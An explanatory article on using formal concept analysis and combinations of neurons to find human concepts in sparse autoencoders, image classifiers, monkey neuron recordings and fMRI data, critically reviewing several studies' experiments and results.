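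Suppose x is a single number, the temperature of a day. One neuron can pick out hot days, since they all lie above some threshold. Mild days take two neurons, one active above 10 degrees and one active below 25. But no set of ReLU neurons can pick out days that are either freezing or very hot, because the hull of these days contains all the mild ones. The join of the freezing and the very hot days also includes the mild days, since its extent is an intersection of neurons too. To get an either-or concept like this, one has to take the union of two extents outside the lattice.

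An either-or concept fails this test only if other inputs lie in between, which is rare in many dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new data point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. The image data that Zhang and colleagues use has 768 dimensions. In that space, a single flat boundary can divide 769 points in general position into any two groups, so even a random selection from that many images would count as a separable concept. Meeting the hull condition on a sample is therefore weak evidence that a concept is natural, or that the same neurons would pick it out among new inputs.

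The number of neurons matters too, because a round region has no flat sides and a finite number of neurons can only approximate it. For smooth, curved convex regions in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of neurons. Halving this bound takes 2.8 times as many neurons in four dimensions and 181 times as many in sixteen.

Many useful concepts may be roughly convex. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in the spaces people use to judge similarity. Tětková and colleagues looked for the same property in networks trained on images, sound, text and other data. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and fed these points through the remaining layers. The class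 regions were approximately convex in every domain. In the last layer they are always convex, because the network's final step is a linear classifier. But these regions are based on the classes the network assigns, and regions based on people's labels may be less convex.

### Top-K neurons

The hull conditions don't apply to Top-K SAEs, in which a neuron with a positive score is still inactive if K others score higher. In the earlier example with K = 2, one neuron scores 1 on every input. If the other two score x + 2 and 2 − x, both outrank it when x is between −1 and 1. The first neuron is then active at both ends of the line and inactive in the middle. No combination of ReLU neurons could produce this shape in the example of freezing and very hot days.

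*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the region of inputs that activate a Top-K neuron as a union of pyramids that open outward from a common corner, so a single neuron can represent an either-or concept. The region's boundaries depend on the weights of the competing neurons as well as the neuron's own. This competition can improve the match with a human concept by removing unrelated inputs, or worsen it by removing inputs that belong. It also limits how many neurons one can combine, because no input activates more than K of them.

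### Suitable neurons may exist without training finding them

Both theorems assume that one can choose the weights freely. In practice, the weights come from training, and nothing in an SAE's training objective rewards boundaries that match human concepts.

An experiment by Hindupur and colleagues illustrates the difference. They placed six clusters of points around a centre, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3, so that no straight line separates an inner cluster from the rest. They scored each neuron by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the neuron's inputs that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster that activates the neuron). Single ReLU neurons reached a perfect 1 on an outer cluster but never more than about 0.5 on an inner one. A neuron that activates on the whole inner cluster and two others of the same size would score 0.5.

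A better boundary can separate an inner cluster and one neighbouring outer cluster from the other four, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. A second line can do the same with the outer cluster on the other side. Only the inner cluster lies in both half-planes, so the intersection of two neurons with two meanings each would isolate it almost perfectly.

Finding such boundaries can be hard even with labelled examples. According to *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026), computers can learn a single half-space in polynomial time, but all previously known algorithms for learning an intersection of two took time essentially exponential in the number of dimensions, n. The paper's new algorithm still takes about 2^√n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Tiegel (2024) proves in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that a large family of statistical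 methods needs either exponentially many queries or precision that increases rapidly with the number of half-spaces. These results concern the worst possible distribution of inputs, and the problem may be much easier for real activations.

### Combining neurons in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs on artificial two-dimensional clusters and on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image or a text. The images came from Imagenette, which has ten classes of photographs. The texts were sentences from Yelp reviews, each labeled with the star rating of its review.

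For each concept, they ranked the neurons by their individual F1 scores, intersected the best N, and measured the intersection's F1 on test data. They tried different values of N, up to 20 on the real data. Each intersection is an extent, so its F1 shows how well at least one extent in the lattice matches the concept. An exhaustive search on the smaller SAEs for artificial data found only slightly better combinations.

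| Data | Concept | SAE | F1, one neuron | F1, several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate clusters | surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (7 neurons) |
| separate clusters | surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (3 neurons) |
| separate clusters | outer cluster | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (3 neurons) |
| overlapping clusters | overlaps one other | ReLU | 0.710 | 0.928 (4 neurons) |
| overlapping clusters | overlaps three others | ReLU | 0.283 | 0.626 (5 neurons) |
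| Imagenette | tench (a fish) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (5 neurons) |
| Yelp | one-star sentences | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (3 neurons) |

The surrounded cluster behaves as the theorems predict. Every half-plane that covers it also covers some of its neighbours, but different neurons exclude different neighbours. The outer cluster can be separated with one boundary, and some of the trained SAEs had a neuron that did so perfectly. The SAE in the table didn't, so it took three poorly placed neurons to pick out the cluster. A concept may therefore take several neurons because no single boundary can separate it, or because the SAE lacks the right neuron.

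The scores for the artificial clusters come from the best of ten training runs for each setting. Retraining could change these scores substantially, although the overall trends stayed the same.

The gain on Yelp is small, perhaps partly because of the labels, since a one-star review can contain neutral or even friendly sentences. Tench and one-star sentences were the easiest classes to separate in their data sets, judging by the errors of a linear classifier, so these two results don't represent the typical class.

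Adding a neuron to an intersection can raise precision by removing unrelated inputs, but it can also lower recall by removing inputs that belong to the concept. In very sparse SAEs, neurons tend to cover different parts of a concept. If one neuron is active on half of the tench pictures and another on the other half, their intersection contains no tench pictures. For these SAEs, F1 usually fell from the first added neuron onward. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose and then fell. In dense SAEs it rose slowly, because broad neurons are often active together and each one excludes few inputs. The best number of neurons increased with the average number of active neurons, with a rank correlation between 0.76 and 0.82.

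### Single neurons and linear classifiers

Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 Imagenette and Yelp classes got their best score from several neurons. But when Zhang and colleagues compared all the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 classes got their best score from a single Top-K neuron. This considerably weakens the case for intersections when one is free to choose the SAE, because most of these classes could be found by checking neurons one at a time, without a lattice.

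However, the single neuron isn't necessarily simpler. Which inputs activate it already depends on the competing neurons, so the Top-K gate excludes some inputs that an intersection would otherwise have to exclude. A person can inspect the inputs that activate the neuron without knowing about this competition, but can't tell from its weights alone why it is active on them.

A linear classifier on the original Imagenette embeddings did better than any SAE, with an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best Top-K combinations and 0.752 for the best ReLU combinations. (These must be averages over classes, because a single Top-K neuron reached 0.98 on tench.) But the classifier had more supervision, since all its weights were fitted using the labels. It was also scored on the same images it was trained on. The SAEs were trained without labels, and the labels were used only to choose among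 their neurons afterward.

A linear classifier draws one flat boundary per class, and each ReLU neuron also draws one flat boundary. If one such boundary separates each class almost perfectly, a single ReLU neuron with the right weights could do the same for each class, at least on those images. The geometry of the classes therefore can't explain why the ReLU combinations stopped at 0.752. More likely, training didn't produce the boundaries these classes need.

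Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by giving both approaches the same labels. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Some classifiers used the original activations, and others used the 16 or 128 SAE neurons whose activations differed most between the two answers. The researchers then used validation data to choose a classifier for each task. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier on 14 tasks, and including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE classifiers also didn't improve the average score when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

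These classifiers weighted each SAE neuron separately and used the strength of its activation, so plain intersections are unlikely to do better. Training a classifier is the obvious choice when labels for a concept exist, but a lattice could find groups that nobody has labeled yet.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained SAEs on Imagenette without any pictures of tench, then looked for combinations of neurons that picked out tench anyway. The best Top-K combination reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single neuron when tench was in the training data. The best ReLU F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61. The lattice of an SAE can therefore contain a fairly good concept for a class missing from its training data. However, tench is the easiest class to separate, and the researchers still needed labels to find the right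 neurons.

### A hierarchy without meaning

An extent that matches a concept well can still have a misleading place in the lattice. Zhang and colleagues tested this with twelve partly overlapping clusters in two dimensions, none of which was a subtype of another. They computed each cluster's closure (the region where all the neurons shared by its training points are active) and counted a cluster as a parent if its closure contained another whole cluster.

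In very sparse SAEs, with about two active neurons per input, 59% of clusters for ReLU and 76% for Top-K had the same closure as another cluster. With about 64 active neurons per input, roughly three quarters of the closures contained no other whole cluster. Denser activity thus gave more specific descriptions, even though individual neurons remained broad.

A hierarchy still appeared, and it followed the positions of the clusters. The closure of an inner cluster contained on average 92–95% of the neighbouring cluster further out, while the closure of an outer cluster contained only 70–73% of its inner neighbour. This is likely because each neuron is active on a half-plane, which has only one boundary. A neuron whose active side faces away from the centre and includes an inner cluster is also active on whatever lies further out in that direction. A neuron active on the outer cluster can have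 its boundary between the two clusters and so be inactive on the inner one.

The order in a lattice records which inputs activate which neurons, and this order may or may not correspond to a relation between meanings. If someone had named the inner cluster "vehicles" and its outer neighbour "bicycles", the SAE would have appeared to have learned that bicycles are vehicles. Swapping the names would have reversed the apparent relation, making vehicles a kind of bicycle.

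The same containment also led to wrong names. The researchers named the combination of neurons chosen for each cluster after the cluster it matched best. This name was wrong for 83% of parent clusters with ReLU and 80% with Top-K, but for fewer than 5% of child clusters. In 70–74% of cases, the name came from the cluster with the largest share of its points inside the closure. A person who names an extent by looking at its inputs could make the same mistake, and the risk is greatest for the broad concepts near the top of the lattice.

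A similar problem affects other work on the geometry of language models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that right angles and regular shapes among the directions for words arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces and appear practically everywhere, including where no hierarchy of meaning should exist. Some researchers had taken these patterns as signs of such a hierarchy.

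One response is to require more than containment. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also test whether a child's inputs are more alike than its parent's, whether the children of one parent resemble each other, and whether an active parent usually comes with at least one active child. In SAEs trained on images, they found a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but parent neurons often became inactive or weakened when a child was active. An activation table shows an inactive parent as a missing cross, but it doesn't show weakening. The two resemblance tests use distances between embeddings, so a hierarchy that arises only from the positions of clusters, as in the experiment with twelve clusters, might also pass them.

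## What people could read from brain recordings and image classifiers

People can recognise some of the concepts in lattices built from real neurons. Endres and Földiák were the first to look for them with formal concept analysis. They used recordings from 26 cells in area STSa, a part of a monkey's temporal lobe where some cells respond to faces. After the selection described earlier, they had table A, with 364 pictures and 13 cells, and table B, with 600 pictures and 12 cells.

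The cells were not recorded simultaneously, so a filled block in these tables shows that each of the cells tends to respond to each of the pictures, but not whether the cells ever fired together. Endres and Földiák wanted to repeat the analysis with simultaneous recordings to find out whether the brain uses these combinations.

### Faces and round things

In lattice A, Endres and Földiák identified a group of connected concepts that contain only faces. Human and cartoon faces first appear near the top of this group, in concepts with three cells in their intents. Most of the lower concepts each add a single monkey face, and the lowest have seven cells in their intents. Endres and Földiák took this as a sign that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents humans or cartoons. They saw the same pattern in most of their lattices.

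In a third table, with 16 cells and 310 pictures, Endres and colleagues found the faces of the monkey's human caregivers among the monkey faces at the bottom of the lattice. The extra detail may therefore depend on how important a face is to the monkey, not on the species of the face. The lattice also grouped the backs of heads separately from front and side views.

Part of this pattern could be due to the number of cells each picture activates. There are 286 ways to choose three cells out of 13, but 1,716 ways to choose seven. Even if the cells were activated at random, a picture that activates seven would be more likely to have a unique set of active cells than one that activates three. The safer conclusion is that monkey faces activate more of the recorded cells than cartoon faces do.

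In lattice B, Endres and Földiák found face concepts next to concepts that also contain other things, most of them "roundish". A concept below both groups contains pictures of round faces. They suggest that each cell acts as a constraint and that the brain represents a picture by the constraints it satisfies, which is known as a product-of-experts code. The example is weak evidence for this, because the meet of two concepts always contains exactly the pictures they share, and most faces are round anyway. It does show an advantage of lattices over tree-based clustering, in which a group can't belong to both "face" and "round".

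To check that the concepts were meaningful, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses. A naive observer could then no longer label the concepts as "round", "face" or "other monkeys", which shows that similar pictures tend to activate the same cells. But shuffling would also destroy the meaning of single cells, so it doesn't show that combinations of cells are easier to interpret than individual ones. The original concepts also remained when they used the higher threshold mentioned earlier.

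Priss gives better evidence for combinations in *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis*, after looking for concepts in these lattices that match everyday words. Priss identifies concepts for front views, side views and backs of heads, and for round items. Concepts near the top have large extents whose pictures share no obvious single feature, while those at the bottom tend to be individual monkeys and caregivers. Priss infers that each cell responds reliably to a core group of pictures and also to some others. If the others differ from cell to cell, requiring several cells to be active removes them. But Priss co-wrote the 16-cell study, so this isn't an independent reading. Priss stresses that the lattice is only a model and that the brain doesn't compute it.

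Endres and colleagues conclude that about seven cells are enough for quite specific concepts. They consider this biologically plausible because a neuron in the human brain connects to only about one in ten million others. But seven is nearly half of the 16 cells in the table, and a concept that is specific among 310 pictures may not be specific among a million. The researchers say they can only speculate about larger samples.

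They also found that most cells appear directly below the top of the lattice, which they took to mean that the cells are largely independent. This is a weak test, because a single exception can make two closely related cells look independent.

The full lattices were too large to print on a page, so the published diagrams of lattices A and B show parts that the researchers selected. The labels are the researchers' own informal descriptions.

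### One person in a brain scanner

Recording from single neurons requires surgery, so human data are rare. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, but it measures changes in blood oxygen instead of spikes, and each measuring point, or voxel, covers many neurons. Endres, Adam and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the Semantic Structure of Human fMRI Brain Recordings*, applied formal concept analysis to fMRI data from one man. He viewed 72 grey photographs of mammals, birds, vegetables, flowers, furniture, vehicles, tools and musical instruments, each 96 times over seven days.

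The researchers compared the primary visual cortex (V1), which handles early stages of vision, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps recognise objects. They chose the 100 most informative voxels in each region and first gave each voxel its own threshold, but the signals were so noisy that the lattices were very large and impossible to interpret. They then compressed the voxels into a few combined signals before applying thresholds. This revealed a distinction between animate and inanimate objects, but many noisy concepts remained.

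Their final method describes each picture by K yes-or-no features, and the signal in voxel d is modelled as

V_d = f_1d × A_1 + … + f_Kd × A_K + noise.

A_k is 1 if the picture has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and f_kd is the nonnegative amount that feature k adds to the voxel. The program learns both from the data. The features then serve as the columns of the activation table.

With two features, the IT lattice separated the animals from almost everything else. One concept introduced 22 pictures, including all 18 mammals and birds, and another introduced the remaining 50. With five features, one concept introduced 14 pictures, all animals, and another introduced 13, nine of them plants. The V1 lattices mixed animals with other objects and seemed to group pictures partly by shape, such as round or long and thin.

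With five features, however, the pictures had 21 different patterns in V1 but only 12 in IT, so V1 would be better for identifying which picture the man was looking at. A table can therefore be good for classification even if its concepts don't match everyday categories.

Slides with the same title by Endres, Giese and Noppeney (2012) show somewhat different IT lattices. With two features, the animal concept introduces 20 pictures instead of 22, and with five, the animals fall into several smaller groups. Both versions separate animals from other things, but the finer groups are less certain.

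The man also rated how familiar each picture was and how similar each pair was, on scales from 1 to 7. To compare these ratings with the features, Endres and colleagues counted one pair as at least as similar as another if its two pictures shared every feature the other two shared and both lacked every feature the other two both lacked. They then calculated how often the man's ratings agreed with this ordering. For familiarity, they tested whether he rated a picture at least as familiar as another if the other had all the same features, since the brain should need less effort for familiar things.

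| Number of features | Similarity: agreement | Similarity: shuffled | Familiarity: agreement | Familiarity: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.572 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.572 |

The shuffled values are above 0.5 because equal ratings count as agreement. Similarity ratings agreed with the features significantly more often than chance for every number of features from two to ten. Endres added in a later talk, *Making the latent category structure of fMRI data explicit*, that features from early visual cortex showed no such relationship. The result for familiarity is much weaker. It was significant for only five of the nine numbers of features, and not for eight, which described the IT data best.

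The similarity test is the best quantitative evidence from the brain studies because it compares the features with judgements the man made outside the scanner. But those judgements come from only one person. Like the fidelity test on the fruit classifiers, the similarity test doesn't measure whether people can name the concepts.

With eight features, the lattice had more than 200 concepts and no longer fitted on a page. Eight features allow at most 256 concepts, so most combinations of features were the intent of some concept, and the lattice revealed little structure among the features.

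### Four kinds of fruit

Researchers can measure every neuron in an artificial network, but the lattices quickly become too large to read. Even the smallest of the fruit lattices that Hirth and Hanika computed has more than 5,000 concepts. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they therefore look at four of the 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables: a plum, a cherry and two apples (Red 1 and Pink Lady).

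They chose these because the cherry and the plum have identical rows in the Inception V3 table, as do the two apples in the EfficientNet-B0 table. In the ResNet50 table, the cherry and the plum are quite distinct. The networks themselves may still distinguish all four fruits, because the crosses record only the signs of the output weights. Inception V3 classified 98.3% of the test images correctly.

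Identical rows can also occur by chance. If the 16 neurons in each table were on or off at random, any two rows would match with a probability of 1 in 65,536. There are 8,515 pairs of fruits, so we would expect 0.13 matches per network, or about 0.65 across the five networks, and two matches is not much more than that. The similarity of the matched fruits is better evidence against chance, since a random pair would rarely be two apples or two closely related stone fruits, but two pairs are still very little evidence.

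Hirth and Hanika measure the similarity of two fruits by counting the concepts that contain both. Fruits with identical rows share all their concepts. If two fruits have s active neurons in common, they can share at most 2^s concepts, so a few extra shared neurons can make a pair look much more similar. Counting the shared neurons would be simpler and wouldn't require a lattice.

The lattice also shows which combinations of neurons group fruits together. Hirth and Hanika draw all the concepts that contain the plum and colour those that also contain the cherry or the apples. Readers can follow the diagram down to see where the plum separates from the other fruits, but the diagram doesn't show what the shared neurons represent.

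For that, they turn to background knowledge. They collected the shape, colour and scientific classification of each fruit, taking the classification from German and English Wikipedia. Subgroup discovery, the search for readable descriptions mentioned earlier, works in both directions, describing neurons by properties of fruits and properties of fruits by neurons. Hirth and Hanika give two examples:

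- If a fruit is not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped, neuron 13 is off.
- If neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all off, the fruit is orange in colour, with a confidence of about 0.54.

A rule's confidence is the share of fruits meeting its condition that also have the property, so nearly half of the fruits that meet the second rule's condition are not orange. Naming a neuron after a single rule is also risky, because if both rules describe the same network, neuron 13 is off for many fruits that are not orange and for some that are.

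The second rule tests a formal concept directly. The fruits for which all three neurons are off form an extent in the lattice with negated columns, and this extent picks out orange fruits with a precision of 0.54. With 16 neurons, there are 4,480 ways to choose three of them and require each to be on or off. A search through so many conditions on only 131 fruits will find some good matches by chance. Repeating the search with shuffled fruit names would show how good these chance matches are. Hirth and Hanika describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

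### Naming one neuron at a time

Concept induction also uses background knowledge, but it describes each neuron separately. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a network that classifies scenes such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in these images. A program linked the objects to about two million categories derived from Wikipedia and searched for a description that fits the first group of images but not the second.

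The researchers then searched Google for new images matching each label, and confirmed the label if at least 80% of those images activated the neuron. They confirmed 19 different labels for a layer of 64 neurons. They confirmed 14 when the language model GPT-4 proposed the labels, and five with CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to common English words.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. On images they had set aside, 29 of these neurons responded significantly more strongly to images for their own label than to those for other labels.

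The 80% rule ignores how often a neuron is active on other images, which varies a lot:

| Label | Active on images for this label | Active on images for other labels |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| skyscraper (neuron 43) | 100% | 67% |
| fence | 99% | 78% |

The last column averages 53% across the 32 confirmed neurons. Even the crosswalk neuron does not reliably indicate a crosswalk. If one image in ten showed a crosswalk, only about 28% of the images that activate this neuron would show one. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes telling users how likely a label is to be right when its neuron is active. It also suggests that groups of neurons that are active together may carry more specific information.

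These results don't test maximal bicliques, because each label describes a single neuron. Even a label such as "pillow, ceiling fan" uses two human categories to describe one neuron. Dalal and colleagues left patterns involving several neurons for later work.

Combinations of neurons might identify a concept better than single neurons do. Six of the neurons in the 2026 study have the label "snowy mountain", and each is also active on 41% to 68% of the images for other labels. If their responses were independent, all six would be active on about 80% of the snowy mountains but on 2.5% of the other images. The real improvement would probably be much smaller, because an image that wrongly activates one of these neurons is likely to activate others too. It could be measured from an activation table of the same images.

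### What a small lattice can establish

Inspecting part of a lattice by hand can establish that it contains some concepts people recognise, but not how common they are if the researchers choose which part to show. For the monkey lattices, researchers could mix randomly chosen extents with shuffled ones, ask people who don't know which are which to name them, and test the names on new pictures. The difference between the two success rates would show how much meaning the lattice contains.

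The fMRI lattices with two and five features avoid the selection problem, because Endres and colleagues printed them in full. But they became readable only after a statistical model had reduced 100 voxels to a few features. The other tables were also unusually narrow. The monkey tables covered at most 16 neurons, and Hirth and Hanika added a layer of 16 units to their networks so that people could understand the result.

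## Looking for human concepts among a language model's features

The lattices of monkey neurons and fruit classifiers were small enough for people to inspect, at least in part. The tables from a language model's SAEs are far too large for that, so Zhang and colleagues instead started with concepts people already have and looked up where each one belongs in the lattice.

Most of Zhang and colleagues' concepts concern spelling, such as "starts with s". A program can label every token for these concepts without human judgement, and the concepts nest exactly, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The task comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). The 36 SAEs come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 200 SAEs. Half are ReLU and half are Top-K. Each type comes in three sizes, with about 4,000,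 16,000 or 65,000 neurons, and each size has six levels of sparsity. All of them take as input the activations of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the 168,964 tokens to choose neurons and the rest to test them.

The model clearly represents first letters, since a linear classifier trained on its activations, called a probe, correctly identified the first letter of 95.8% of the test tokens. If a letter is not found among the SAE's neurons, the cause is therefore the SAE or the search method. Chanin and colleagues had already found that no single SAE neuron did as well as a probe. In their sparse SAEs, the best neuron for a letter was usually precise but missed many tokens starting with that letter, while in dense SAEs it activated on most of them but also on many unrelated tokens.

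### Why exact closure fails

Under the exact definition, the intent of "starts with s" consists of the neurons active on every token that starts with s. An average letter has about 5,200 training tokens. A neuron that was inactive on a random one in a thousand tokens would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of being active on all 5,200. The neurons in the intent are therefore mostly ones that are active on nearly every token.

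Zhang and colleagues call a human concept's place in the lattice its node. They say a concept has no usable node if no neuron covers it, or if every neuron that covers it is active on more than half of all tokens. With exact closure, the larger concept had no usable node in 96% of the nested pairs they examined. The lattice still keeps the order of the concepts, but only because it puts almost all of them at the top.

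They therefore used the relaxed rule described earlier, under which a neuron counts as covering a concept if it covers at least 70% of the concept's tokens, and one set counts as lying in another if at least 70% of its tokens do.

Relaxing the rule gives up some of the guarantees of formal concept analysis, so two things can happen that the exact rule prevents. First, A can be mostly in B, and B mostly in C, while A and C share no tokens. Suppose A has 100 tokens, 70 of them in B, and B has 1,000 tokens, 700 of them in C. The 70 tokens that A shares with B could all be among the 300 tokens of B that lie outside C, so A may have nothing in common with C. Second, a neuron can cover "starts with s" and still be inactive on every token that starts with "st".

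### Choosing a node

Several neurons may cover the same concept, so combining them into one node requires a rule. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice of rule with an example of eight tokens and four neurons, in which the concept C consists of the first five tokens.

| Token | In C | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | yes | × | × | | |
| t2 | yes | × | × | × | |
| t3 | yes | × | × | × | |
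| t4 | yes | × | × | × | |
| t5 | yes | × | | × | × |
| t6 | no | × | × | | × |
| t7 | no | × | | | × |
| t8 | no | × | | | |

Only neuron a is active on all of C, and it is also active on everything else, so the exact closure of C is the whole table. Under the 70% rule, a, b and c all cover C. The possible nodes are:

| Rule | Neurons used | Tokens in the node | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
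| exact closure | a | all eight | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| intersection of all covering neurons | a, b, c | t2, t3, t4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| smallest covering neuron | c | t2, t3, t4, t5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The intersection is closest to classical formal concept analysis, but it contains only 60% of C, so C no longer lies in its own node. Each covering neuron may miss up to 30% of the concept, and the intersection excludes everything that any of them misses. If four neurons each independently missed a random tenth, their intersection would contain only 66% of the concept. On the real data, 99% of letters in ReLU SAEs and 84% in Top-K SAEs fell outside their own node for this reason. With the smallest covering neuron instead, the figures were 4% and 3%.

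Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise that intersects a few neurons. It starts with the smallest covering neuron and picks others from the 50 smallest. At each step it adds the neuron that most improves F1, provided that the intersection still contains the concept. It stops when no addition raises F1 or when it has ten neurons. In the small example it stops at c because adding b would lower F1 from 0.89 to 0.75.

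They use the smallest covering neuron by default, so most of their results are not a pure test of maximal bicliques. An SAE with 4,096 neurons has at most 4,096 single-neuron extents, but its full lattice may have millions of extents. A poor match under the default rule therefore doesn't rule out a better match from a combination of neurons.

### How well the letters match

Zhang and colleagues checked each of the 26 letters against each of 36 SAEs, making 936 pairs. They counted a pair as a match if the SAE had a node that held at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and at least 70% of the node's own tokens started with it. Only 5% of all pairs matched, with rates of 9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs.

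In 61% of the pairs, the node held its own letter and no other letter as a whole, though it could still contain thousands of tokens that begin with other letters. The node typically held nearly all of its letter's tokens, with a median recall of 0.97, but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's token set, so only a little over a third of its tokens started with that letter. Choosing the neuron with the best F1 instead of the smallest covering neuron left the share of matches at 5%.

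These averages include some dense SAEs, with up to 694 neurons active per token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with 20 to 200 active neurons per token (L0), where earlier work found the most interpretable neurons. In the smallest Top-K SAEs, with 20 to 40 active neurons per token, the round trip led back to the original letter for about half of the letters, meaning that the smallest human concept containing 70% of the node was that letter. Over all 36 SAEs, this happened for only 6% of letters. A researcher looking for letter neurons could therefore do much better than average by choosing the right SAE.

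The extra tokens in a node follow a pattern. A letter's node contained 25% to 90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3% to 27% of those with it in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the typical node means roughly "the letter near the start". Their examples for b include "getBean" and "listBox", where the B comes fourth or fifth but begins a new word inside the token, so position alone may not fully explain which tokens a node contains.

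No short description fits these nodes well. "Starts with the letter", "contains the letter", two versions in between and a rule written by a language model each reached an F1 of 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. The language model's rule for the letter b had scored 0.93 on a smaller test sample, but that sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions, so an overly broad rule lost few points.

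Most of the tokens missing from a node are not English. For example, the node for b misses Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". In the typical nodes, which contain the letter and extra tokens, the probe was right on only 36% of the missing tokens, compared with 97% of the letter's tokens inside the node. The model itself seems to represent the first letter of the missing tokens weakly, so the SAE had less signal to capture.

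### Adding more neurons

Zhang and colleagues tested intersections more directly on five of the SAEs. For each letter, they took the neuron most closely aligned with the probe and intersected it with up to four others, chosen to raise F1 on the training tokens.

| SAE | L0 | F1, one neuron | F1, up to five neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 neurons | 40 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
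| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 160 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 640 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ReLU, 65,000 neurons | 187 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Intersections help most in the densest SAE, where single neurons are broadest, but the result is still poor. In the second row, the neuron has a precision of 0.80 and misses most of the letter's tokens, so removing tokens by intersection helps little.

Concepts that are themselves combinations should suit intersections better. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of human concepts, such as "starts with s" and "has a space in front", and counted how often a set of tokens matched the combined concept with an F1 above 0.7.

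| Combined concept | Best single neuron | Intersection of the two nodes | Best intersection of several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| first letter and second letter | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| first letter, and space in front or capital | 0.0% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| space in front and capital | 0% | 36% | 33% |
| word list, and space in front or capital | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The best evidence for bicliques in the search for human concepts came from capitalized tokens with a space in front, where no SAE had a suitable single neuron but about a third had a suitable pair. Most of the other combinations failed. When a letter was combined with a space or capital, the F1 of the intersection closely followed the F1 of the worse node, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If the node for tokens starting with s also contains many that start with other letters, requiring a space in front does not remove them.

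### What happens to nested concepts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the lattice preserves relations between concepts. They used 1,628 concepts, including letters, prefixes of two or three letters, and 16 handwritten word lists, such as weekdays and countries. These form 1,614 nested pairs, such as "st" inside "s" or weekdays inside words for time, or 58,104 pairs across all 36 SAEs.

A pair stays nested if the smaller concept's node lies strictly inside the larger concept's node. It merges if both concepts have the same node, and separates if neither node lies inside the other. As a control, the researchers replaced the smaller concept with a same-sized random subset of the larger one.

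| Pair | Stays nested | Merges | Comes apart | Larger concept has no usable node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-letter prefix in letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| random subset of letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| word list in its group | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| random subset of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| all pairs, without controls | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

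In the remaining cases, less than 1% in every row, the nodes are nested the wrong way round.

A random subset has no neuron specific to it, so it usually merges with the larger concept. Prefixes separate from the larger concept about 19 times as often as random subsets of the same size, so the prefixes' small size can't explain the result. The SAEs have other neurons for these tokens, but those neurons group them differently from the human hierarchy.

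The prefix "tw" shows how this happens. In a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 neurons and an L0 of 40, the node of t has 10,347 training tokens and the node of w has 5,138. Both nodes can include tokens in which the letter is near the start but not first, so "tw" fits under w as well as t. The rule picks w because its node is smaller, though only 6% of the tokens in that node are also in the node of t. The prefix "wa" also gets the same node as w, but this counts as a merger because w is its first letter.

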